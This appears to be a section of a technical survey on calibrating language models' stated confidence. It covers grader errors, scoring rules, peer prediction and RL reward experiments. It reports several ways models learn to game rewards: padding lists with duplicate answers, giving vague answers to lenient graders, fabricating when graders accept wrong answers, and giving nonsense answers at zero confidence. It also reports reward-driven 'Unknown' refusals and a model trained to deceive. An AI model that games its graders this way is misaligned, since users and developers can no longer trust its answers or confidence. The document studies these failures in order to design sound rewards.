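Nakkiran and colleagues describe sorting answers into classes as a function that takes a question and a text and returns a class. The simplest function compares strings after removing capitals and punctuation. A looser one accepts any text that contains the reference answer, and another, which takes more compute, has a language model compare the text with the reference. Without a reference, a model's own samples can still be grouped by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar did this in 2023 by putting two texts in the same class if each implied the other. They then computed the semantic entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of a class instead of a string. In their example about the capital of France, the entropy is 0.94 over strings and 0.33 over classes.

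The right way to group answers depends on the purpose of the grouping. "Westcliff-on-Sea" implies "Essex" but not the reverse, so a test of mutual implication puts them in different classes, but a grader whose reference answer is "Essex" would normally accept both.

A developer can also fix the classes in advance. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) does so and calls the probability outside them "unexpressed mass". This mass can exceed the remainder, because it includes any wordings of a listed answer that the grouping fails to recognise.

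### Calibration over meanings

Pre-training scores the probability of each token, so it isn't obvious that a model's probabilities for meanings should be right. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of why they often are. Suppose a model's most likely meaning is right only 60% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 0.7. Scaling down the probabilities of all the wordings of that meaning so that they total 0.6 would raise the average logarithmic score by 0.023. A well-trained model should have no such easy improvement left. They prove that a model is calibrated for its most likely answer class exactly when no adjustment of this kind can improve its score.

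The adjustment has to start with the first token, so the model must be able to predict from the question alone how likely it is to arrive at each meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration when three conditions hold:

- The model learned from the logarithmic score, as in pre-training or supervised fine-tuning.
- The questions resemble its training data. Questions about popular misconceptions may not.
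- The model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write.

Part of this argument is still conjecture, because the proofs cover only weaker versions of some steps. But the predictions did well in more than 650 tests, with 50 samples for each question. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all of them, even models with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer to school problems was almost always right, although many chains of reasoning led to other answers. In one family of 7-billion-parameter models, supervised fine-tuning did little harm to calibration, but further training on preferences between replies made it much worse.

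Commercial chatbots have usually had the second kind of training. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested five of these chatbots with a measure called Sem-ECE. They sampled 50 answers to each question, had GPT-5.4 group them by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the chatbot's confidence.

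Using the same samples to choose the answer and to measure its share makes the confidence too high. If a model gives two answers with equal probability and we draw three samples, the more common answer has an average share of 0.75. Choosing the answer from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half fixes this. The table gives the calibration error of this version and of the models' stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many fields.

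| Model | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: error of stated confidence | SimpleQA: error of agreement | Humanity's Last Exam: error of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

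Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence in 12 of 15 comparisons, but it was still a poor guide to correctness. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer made up about 84% of its answers on average, although its accuracy was 48%. Agreement measures how consistently a model answers, and a model can repeat the same false birthplace fifty times. The held-out version is also slightly biased towards low confidence, which reduces an overconfident model's measured error without making the estimate more accurate.

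### How a grader's errors become incentives

Suppose the grader rejects a fraction a of right answers and accepts a fraction b of wrong ones. An answer with probability p of being right then has probability

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

of being marked right. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for reporting this number, because the verdict is the only outcome that affects the score. With a = 0.42 and b = 0, an honest 40% becomes 0.4 × 0.58 = 23%, and a certainty becomes 58%. Under the threshold rule with a stated threshold of 25%, the model does better to decline than to name A.

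If a and b were the same for every answer, a developer who knew them could convert the reports back, but in practice they vary between answers. Suppose A has changed its name twice, so the grader rejects 60% of correct replies naming A but always recognises B. The grader then marks A right 16% of the time and B 20%, so B becomes the best single answer.

A lenient grader can bring fabrication back. If it accepts 40% of wrong answers, even a guess naming one of the 400 minor places has about a 40% chance of being marked right. At a 25% threshold, stating that guess as fact then earns 0.20 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

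Error rates of this size are realistic. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared nine graders with people who looked up the facts. The graders judged answers from five older systems to ordinary factual questions. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the average credit that a grader withheld from right answers and gave to wrong ones. The remaining columns apply the formula above to three honest probabilities. The formula also holds for partial credit under the quadratic score, where the best report is the average credit.

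| Grader | Withheld from right answers | Given to wrong answers | Honest 0.1% becomes | Honest 40% becomes | Honest 100% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Text contains the reference | 0.28 | 0.06 | 6% | 32% | 72% |
| BEM, a trained equivalence model | 0.15 | 0.40 | 40% | 58% | 85% |
| Language model with the references | 0.20 | 0.03 | 3% | 34% | 80% |
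| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 | 7% | 41% | 92% |

Exact match probably does so badly here because many of the answers are full sentences. FactForm, the grader Feng and colleagues developed, looks almost perfect at 40% only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel there.

FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference and contains no material error. For any other answer, it uses a note compiled from Wikipedia. The search for this note uses only the question, so the answer cannot influence the evidence. A language model then fills in a short form about the answer, and a program converts the form into a score. This helps most where the references are incomplete or out of date. About 30% of the answers labelled wrong in the dataset were factually correct. For answers labelled right, simple comparison with the references was more accurate than FactForm.

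These error rates are averages over answers from models that had not been trained to satisfy the grader. During training, the same grader would score a model's answers thousands of times and reward the wrong answers it accepts, so those rare errors could become common.

### When only the labels change

Grading errors can also mislead a developer who is choosing between calibration methods. Feng and colleagues asked two models to answer questions and state their confidence. They graded the answers by exact match, fitted formulas to correct the stated confidence, and kept the formula with the best Brier score.

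On 141 held-out answers, exact match marked 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%) as wrong and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen formulas scored 0.239 Brier points better than the models' raw confidence when exact match supplied the labels, but 0.103 points worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when humans labeled the same answers.

One of the answers shows how the reversal happens. It was correct, with a raw confidence of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.72 from a fitted formula, so the squared errors should have been 0 and 0.08. Exact match marked the answer wrong, which changed the errors to 1 and 0.52 and made the formula look much better. Such a mistake shifts the difference between the squared errors by twice the difference between the two confidences. Mistakes in the same direction add up, and having a language model grade each answer several times removes only the random part of its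 errors.

The chosen formulas made the models too cautious. In a program that shows only answers with at least 80% confidence, applying the formulas would withhold 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than using the raw confidence, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

The effect was much smaller in a second study with 255 new questions. The chosen formula was again worse by human labels, by 0.017, and the interval included zero. So exact match can reverse the comparison, but we can't tell from these results how often it does. The study tested only formulas applied after training, although a model trained on the same labels would have the same incentive to understate its confidence.

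### Duplicate and vague answers

When a reply lists several answers, the grader must compare them with each other as well as with the truth. Under the quadratic score, with every unnamed answer given a probability of zero, "A, 40%" scores 0.16 on average. If the model lists A under two different names, each at 40%, and the grader treats them as separate answers, the average rises to 0.32, and with ten names it would be 1.60.

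Merging the duplicates and adding their probabilities removes the gain, because two entries at 40% then count as a claim that A is 80% likely, which earns 0.16 − (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0. But the merging has to be very reliable. If the grader notices a duplicate with probability s, the model does best by giving each copy p/(1 + s), and the pair earns 2p²/(1 + s) on average. This is more than the p² earned by listing A once whenever s is below 1. With s = 0.9, the model would list A twice at 21% and earn 0.168 instead of 0.16. In this case, the fixed penalty of 0.01 per entry, suggested earlier to keep lists short, just outweighs the gain from the second copy.

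The two-sample estimate of the quadratic score has a similar weakness. It subtracts a point when both samples give the same wrong answer, so a model could avoid the penalty by wording a made-up answer differently each time.

Merging too much causes the opposite problem. If the grader treats A and B as the same place, the model can name either with 60% confidence and earn 0.36. Accepting the region as a correct answer has the same effect on a larger scale. Under the correctness-plus-Brier reward, "the region, 70%" earns 0.49, while "A, 40%" earns 0.16. "Somewhere in the world, 100%" would earn the maximum of 1 if the grader accepted it.

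Partial credit does not fully solve this. When its note does not resolve the case, FactForm gives 0.85 to an answer that is right but broader than the reference. Naming the region would therefore earn an average credit of 0.60, while naming A would earn 0.40. Naming A would earn more only if the credit for the region were below 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, and this limit would differ on another question. Rejecting all broad answers removes the incentive to be vague, but it also gives no credit to a model that knows only the region. FactForm's scale may be reasonable for an evaluation, where readers can inspect the answers, but as a reward it would need a separate measure of specificity.

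### A judge that has no answer key

When there is no reference answer, a language model can estimate the probability that an answer is right. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests this in training, using a 26-billion-parameter judge that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any text. The judge is run on each question twice, with the options in both orders. The reward is the average of the two probabilities, adjusted with a formula fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

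They used several rewards to train the small model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 500 other problems. The ordinary judge in the table is a general language model of about the same size, with the same adjustments.

| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, no reference | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge, no reference | 76.8% |
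| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge did as well as the answer key, and the random-reward results show that not just any training would have helped. The difference between the two judges could be due to chance. On the answers the model wrote during training, the calibrated judge had a calibration error of 0.074, versus 0.141 for the ordinary judge, and it did not become more lenient as training went on.

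The judge did worse when the training used only problems that the small model usually failed. Its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The model trained with the judge reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for the model trained with the answer key, but with one run of each, the difference could be due to chance. The judge was also too sure of computer code. When it gave code a probability above 0.9, the code was right 74% of the time, presumably because a judge that only reads a program can miss an unusual case in which the program fails.

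This reward trains the model to answer correctly but does not train its stated confidence. A developer could use the same judge to train confidence by replacing the verdict c in the Brier score with the judge's probability. The model would then do best by reporting the average probability it expects from the judge. On the hard problems, this would teach it to report 28% when the true figure was 17%. The judge therefore has to be calibrated on each kind of question the model can distinguish, not just on average.

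Mathematics is also a favourable subject because a judge can check the steps of a solution. By contrast, the reply "A" gives a judge nothing to check when the question is where the engraver was born. If the judge relies on the same few sources as the model, it will assign A a probability of about 40% whether or not A is right, so its reward adds no new information about the truth.

### Questions with no settled answer

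Some questions have no trusted verdict. The relevant parish registers may have burned, or historians may disagree about them. Even in the fact-checked sample of Feng and colleagues, the two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers. Other questions, such as whether a restaurant is good, have no objective answer.

Economists have developed rewards for such cases that compare people's reports with each other. The obvious reward, a point for agreeing with someone else, discourages unusual reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers have a pleasant experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A customer who has a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next customer will have a pleasant one, so a customer rewarded for agreement would report a pleasant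 experience.

Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast of another person's report. If a customer reports a bad experience, the system forecasts a 54% chance that the next customer will report a pleasant one. After a pleasant report, the forecast is 71%. The system then scores the forecast against what the next customer reports. With the logarithmic score, a disappointed customer expects −0.69 from telling the truth and −0.75 from lying. Honesty is best as long as the other customers are honest and the system knows the probabilities. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) instead proposes asking people to predict one another's answers and rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than predicted, so an honest minority view can score well.

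Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question in free text, and a separate model, called the expert, predicts each answer with and without seeing another. An answer s earns

log P(t given s) − log P(t)

for helping the expert to predict answer t. Nobody has to list the possible answers or know the right one. An answer that everyone expected earns little, since the expert could already predict it.

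In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, computed using an expert model with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The result suggests that a weak model may be more useful for comparing answers than for judging them.

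The theory behind the method guarantees less than an answer key does. Honesty is a stable strategy if all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, or approximately stable if there are many models and experts with varied beliefs, but other strategies can be stable too. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) derives a related reward under which honesty is best only up to a consistent relabelling, so a model that always swapped "true" and "false" would get the same reward as an honest one.

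Collusion is a more serious problem, and the theorems of Qiu and colleagues do not cover it. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. If they all graded by length without reading the essays, their grades would agree perfectly. The paper proves that no reward based only on the students' reports can guarantee that honest grading earns the highest reward, unless the system knows in advance how honest grades are distributed. Language models' answers could agree in the same way without any deliberate coordination. If the models all learned from the same mistaken biography, the false birthplace given by one would predict the others' answers very well.

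Peer prediction also cannot make a stated probability represent the chance that an answer is correct. If a model's "A, 40%" is scored on whether another model answers A, the best probability to report is the chance that the other model answers A. When A is a common mistake, even a model that can recognize the mistake must report high confidence in A to score well.

Gao and colleagues recommend spot checks instead. A teaching assistant grades a random selection of the essays that students are grading, and the students earn points for agreeing with the assistant on those and a fixed amount on the rest. Honest grading is then a student's best strategy whatever the other students do, and this method needs fewer checks than combining spot checks with any of the peer-prediction methods they examined. The same idea works for language models. If experts carefully check a random 5% of answers and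 the rest earn a constant, the average reward is a twentieth of the proper score plus a constant, so the best report does not change. The model gets less feedback to learn from, but a small number of reliable verdicts gives a better incentive than a large number that mark 42% of right answers wrong.

Spot checks require someone who can find the truth. If historians disagree about the engraver's birthplace, a developer can instead ask what share of biographical dictionaries give town A, which anyone can check. The answer would show how widely the dictionaries agree, but not how likely they are to be right.

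## Whether trained models follow the incentives

Even with a perfect grader, a proper reward only determines which behaviour scores highest on average. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps, by comparing a few of its own attempts at each question, and the model can stall before it reaches that behaviour or settle on one that is easier to learn. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how a model responds to a reward.

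### Rewards that pay for nonsense

Tan and colleagues used 13 rewards to train small open models to answer questions and state a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The main model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained on one of four datasets: two sets of mathematics problems (BigMath and DeepMath-103K), HotpotQA, and a modified HotpotQA like the one in the RLCR experiments. In the modified set, easy questions come with both of the passages needed to answer them, medium questions come with one, and hard questions come with neither, so the model has to rely on memory. The table shows accuracy after training.

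| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier or logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 63.4% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier score | 67.1% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR) | 66.8% | 40.6% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

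When rewarded by a scoring rule alone, the model almost entirely stopped giving right answers. Even with a reward for correctness added to the logarithmic score or to a doubled Brier score, nonsense given with zero confidence still earns more than an honest answer that is too unlikely to be right. Under the doubled Brier score, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) on average, which is less than the 0 earned by nonsense whenever p is below 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%.

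The drops in accuracy fit these limits fairly well. On BigMath and ordinary HotpotQA, where the model can get about two-thirds of the questions right, neither reward lowered accuracy by more than about four points. On DeepMath, where it can get 42% right, it stopped attempting the questions altogether. On modified HotpotQA, it did this more often on hard questions, and the logarithmic reward cut accuracy by nine-tenths on those and by two-thirds on easy ones. By the end of training, the model was answering some questions with "Unknown" at 0% confidence.

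The usual measures of calibration make this failure look like a success. Across all of modified HotpotQA, the model trained with correctness plus the logarithmic score had a calibration error of 0.02 and an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.06 and 0.75 for the RLCR model. But it was right only 9.5% of the time, while the RLCR model was right 41.7% of the time. A model can easily be well calibrated on nonsense answers by giving them low confidence. The average RLCR reward, which also counts accuracy, was higher for the RLCR model (0.21) than for the model trained with the logarithmic score (0.05).

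Results with Qwen3-4B were less consistent. On modified HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward again lowered accuracy, from 43.7% to 33.3%. On DeepMath, however, the same flawed reward gave the highest accuracy, 78.7%, compared with 45.3% for rewarding correctness only. Tan and colleagues attribute the odd DeepMath results to frequent formatting errors, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rewards. A model that can solve most of the problems is also above the 65% limit most of the time and has less incentive to give up.

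### A logarithmic score that kept accuracy

Training with one version of the logarithmic reward led to about the same accuracy as rewarding correctness only. This version gives 1 + (ln q)/5.3 for a right answer and (ln(1 − q))/5.3 for a wrong one, where 5.3 is the logarithm of 202. With it, accuracy was 66.6% on BigMath, 43.3% on DeepMath and 20.9% on the hard questions of modified HotpotQA.

In theory this reward still has the loophole, but only for confidences below 1/203. Tan and colleagues convert a stated whole number n into the probability (n + 0.5)/101, so the lowest confidence the model can express is 1/202, which rules out the loophole just as clipping would.

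### Sound rewards lean in different directions

Seven of the other rewards strictly meet the conditions Tan and colleagues proved for encouraging both honesty and effort. On three of the four datasets, Qwen2.5-3B trained with any of the seven ended within about two points of the accuracy it reached when rewarded only for correctness. The exception was DeepMath, where the reward that weights all confidence thresholds equally (q for a right answer, q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one) produced an accuracy of only 26.4%.

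The model's initial overconfidence may explain this. Before reinforcement learning, it stated about 93% confidence on DeepMath and was right 16% of the time. A wrong answer at the highest confidence loses 4.3 points under this reward, compared with 1 point under RLCR. Early in training, lowering the confidence would therefore have raised the reward far more than improving the answer.

All sound rewards have the highest expected value when the model states its true probability, but they differ in how much they penalize overstating or understating it. The next table shows the expected loss from misstating a true probability of 40%, followed by how far average confidence exceeded accuracy after training, in percentage points. Tan and colleagues designed the "lenient" reward to penalize overconfidence lightly. It puts about three-quarters of its weight on thresholds below 10%.

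| Reward | Loss from stating 70% | Loss from stating 10% | BigMath, 3B model | Modified HotpotQA, 3B | Modified HotpotQA, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 32 | 55 | 38 |
| Lenient | 0.01 | 0.04 | 18 | 23 | 33 |
| RLCR | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Equal weight on thresholds | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1 | 5 | 18 |

The trend is clear from the first row to the third. The difference between the last two rewards is small, and for the 4B model it runs opposite to the trend. All the models remained somewhat overconfident on average, even when the reward penalized underconfidence less than overconfidence. Such a reward therefore seems to do little to reduce overconfidence, though one that penalizes underconfidence more can clearly make it worse.

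A small overall calibration error can also hide larger errors on easy and hard problems. On BigMath, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.02. On the easiest third of the problems, it was right 95% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 86%. On the hardest third, it was right 31% of the time with an average stated confidence of 50%, so someone who used it only for hard problems would find it badly overconfident.

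### Too little reward for a rare success

Chandak and colleagues ran into a different problem when they trained Qwen3-8B to forecast news events. They used language models to turn about 248,000 articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The forecasting model receives up to five news passages published at least a month before the question's resolution date, then outputs one answer and the probability that it is correct.

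More than 40% of the questions selected at one stage contained the answer. A model trained on unfiltered questions became a worse forecaster, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

They compared three rewards on 207 validation questions:

- **Correctness only.** The model's average RLCR score was negative, so it would have done better to state 0% every time.
- **RLCR.** Both accuracy and the score improved, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.
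- **RLCR plus another point for each right answer.** "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Accuracy was the highest of the three, and the RLCR score was as good as with RLCR alone.

In theory, RLCR does not favour "Unknown". An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.05² = 0.0025, while "Unknown" at 0% confidence earns 0. But random variation in training can easily hide a difference this small. With the additional point for a correct answer, the guess earns 0.0525 on average. Honest confidence still maximises the average reward, because the additional point doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

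At a stated confidence of 5%, RLCR's reward is only 0.10 higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on a kind of question it usually gets wrong, RLCR therefore gives it little incentive to improve on those questions.

The refusals that Tan and colleagues counted for Qwen3-4B fit this explanation. The table covers the hard questions in modified HotpotQA, where a language model judged whether each reply was a refusal. The second column follows from the reward formulas.

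| Reward | Average reward for an honest 5% guess | Refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.050 | 6% | 21.3% |
| Lenient | 0.025 | 11% | 20.7% |
| Correctness plus logarithm ÷ 5.3 | 0.013 | 9% | 20.9% |
| RLCR | 0.0025 | 25% | 18.9% |
| Equal weight on thresholds | 0.0013 | 26% | 18.1% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier score | −0.045 | 53% | 13.8% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.149 | 66% | 10.5% |

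Before training, the model refused 27% of these questions. RLCR hardly changed this, while rewards that give more for an unlikely guess cut refusals to between 6% and 11%. Refusals rose sharply only under the last two rewards, where the guess has a negative expected reward.

Fewer refusals are not necessarily better. When both passages are missing, "not enough information" is a reasonable reply, and Tan and colleagues leave open whether training should encourage it. A forecast with 5% confidence does no harm when the confidence is stated, but it becomes a fabrication if a program or a careless reader drops the number. As a simple safeguard, Chandak and colleagues suggest replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I do not know".

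### How the training algorithm can undo a proper reward

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The original algorithm then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Tan and colleagues left out the division because of a 2025 paper by Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec, which found that GRPO makes models overconfident about outcomes that depend on chance.

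The engraver question shows how this can happen. Suppose that all eight attempts name town A, four with 35% confidence and four with 45%, and that such answers are right 40% of the time. This is what an attempt at 45% counts for under RLCR:

| | If A is right | If A is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.06 | −0.04 | 0 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |

Without the division, the gains and losses cancel, and the model's confidence stays near 40%. The division makes both outcomes count equally, although being wrong should count for less here. Training then pushes the confidence in A down, and would continue until it reached 0%. Confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right would rise to 100% in the same way, so the model ends up reporting only whether an answer is more likely right than wrong.

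Leaving out the division also has a drawback, because the division enlarges small differences in reward. With it, a lucky guess at 5% confidence would count almost as much under RLCR as under the reward with the additional point. Chandak and colleagues also left it out, to keep training stable when rewards vary little. This may partly explain why their RLCR model said "Unknown" so often.

The same parameters produce the answer and the confidence, so a change that improves one can damage the other. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Zhengzhao Ma and others as finding that training on a scoring rule alone can reduce accuracy. Ma's team instead rewards the model for a small absolute difference between its confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy.

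The smoothing matters a great deal because, if the target were a single verdict of 1 or 0, the best confidence to report for an answer with a 40% chance of being right would be 0%. The expected absolute difference would be 0.40, compared with 0.48 for an honest report. Averaging the verdicts over several attempts helps if the attempts differ, as they often do in mathematics. It doesn't help with the engraver if every attempt names A, because then all the attempts are right or all are wrong.

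### Giving the model a smoother target

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* takes the idea of a smoother target further. It samples several answers to a question, converts each into a vector, and measures their spread as the entropy −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of a normalized matrix of similarities between the answers. A curve fitted to questions with known answers converts this entropy into a probability of being wrong, which becomes the target. The model's reward is 1 minus the difference between this target and the uncertainty it states, with any difference below 0.05 counted as 0.05.

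The answers stay fixed during training, so their accuracy does not change. The table compares the method with a Brier reward on Qwen2.5-7B. The training questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions, while GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Training | Factual questions: calibration error | AUROC | GSM8K: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
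| None, with reasoning | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based target | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Verdicts are only ones and zeros, so a model trained on them has to average over many similar questions to learn to say 40%. The entropy-based target gives the model a specific confidence to aim for on each question, which could explain the lower error.

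However, the two trained models separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. On GSM8K they differ almost entirely in their overall confidence, which happened to suit the mathematics problems for only one of them. With one model and one unfamiliar dataset, it is hard to know whether this would happen again. Like other measures of agreement, the target also misses errors that the model repeats consistently, and the fitted curve corrects for them only on average over all questions.

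### Asking for a second confidence

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps the RLCR reward but also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses points for a difference between its confidence in the reasoning and its confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, it loses points in proportion to the square of its confidence in the reasoning. Lee and Lee trained three models on BigMath and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems and six other sets, including SimpleQA, TriviaQA and GPQA.

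| Model | Reward | Mathematics: accuracy | Calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 or 0 | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 or 0 | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
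| Llama-8B | 1 or 0 | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RLCR reduced the first two models' accuracy in mathematics only slightly, but it reduced the Llama model's by more than seven points. RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss and had a lower calibration error in every comparison.

The method's success is hard to explain by incentives. If both additional penalties have a weight of 1, the confidence in A that earns the highest average reward is 32%, not 40%, so the full reward isn't proper. This might help models that tend to be overconfident. But Lee and Lee also tried the penalty for wrong answers by itself, which makes the honest answer confidence optimal, as under RLCR, and the optimal reasoning confidence always 0. This version lowered Qwen2.5-7B's error on the other sets from 0.20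 to 0.15, slightly further than the full method did. Perhaps a model that has learned to report low confidence in its reasoning also reports lower confidence in its answers. If so, the gain comes from a side effect of training that no analysis of the optimum would predict.

### How far learned calibration carries

In their final test, Chandak and colleagues gave their forecaster 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, taken from news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. They used one model to grade answers in training and another in testing, to rule out gains from exploiting the first. The 8-billion-parameter forecaster had a better RLCR score than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size, and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B.

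Calibration also improved on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects), although the training covered only news. This is encouraging because forecasting questions are easy to produce and nobody can memorize their answers in advance.

In a smaller experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained the same model separately on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and on 20,000 free-text questions. Training on free-text questions raised the RLCR score on new free-text questions from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. But free-text training did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Judging a given statement and judging one's own answer seem to be partly separate skills, so results from yes-or-no forecasting may not carry over to free-text questions.

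Training also did not make the forecaster's probabilities fully coherent. On long-range questions, its probability that two events would both happen became more consistent with its probabilities for each event. But its probabilities for a statement and its negation, which should add up to 1, became less consistent, by 46% on one measure and 37% on another.

Lower calibration error on unfamiliar questions doesn't always mean that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Lee and Lee's version of Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.54 on the six other sets with both RLCR and RL-ARC, barely better than chance. Most of its improvement in calibration error there must have come from stating lower confidence in general. Qwen3-8B did better, at 0.66 with RLCR and 0.69 with RL-ARC. An archivist could use Qwen3-8B's stated confidence to decide which birthplaces to check first,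 but would gain almost nothing from Qwen2.5-7B's.

The models trained in these four studies have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The largest model in the experiments described earlier is GPT-OSS-120b, with 120 billion parameters. Turtel and colleagues more than halved its calibration error with the logarithmic score, but only on yes-or-no questions, where the model cannot give a nonsense answer. Tests of finished chatbots measure their calibration without changing their rewards, so they can't show how a large model would respond to a different reward. For a more capable model, fewer questions would fall below the 50% and 65% limits, where the flawed rewards favour nonsense. On the obscure questions that remained, it would have the same incentive as a small model and might learn to give nonsense answers sooner.
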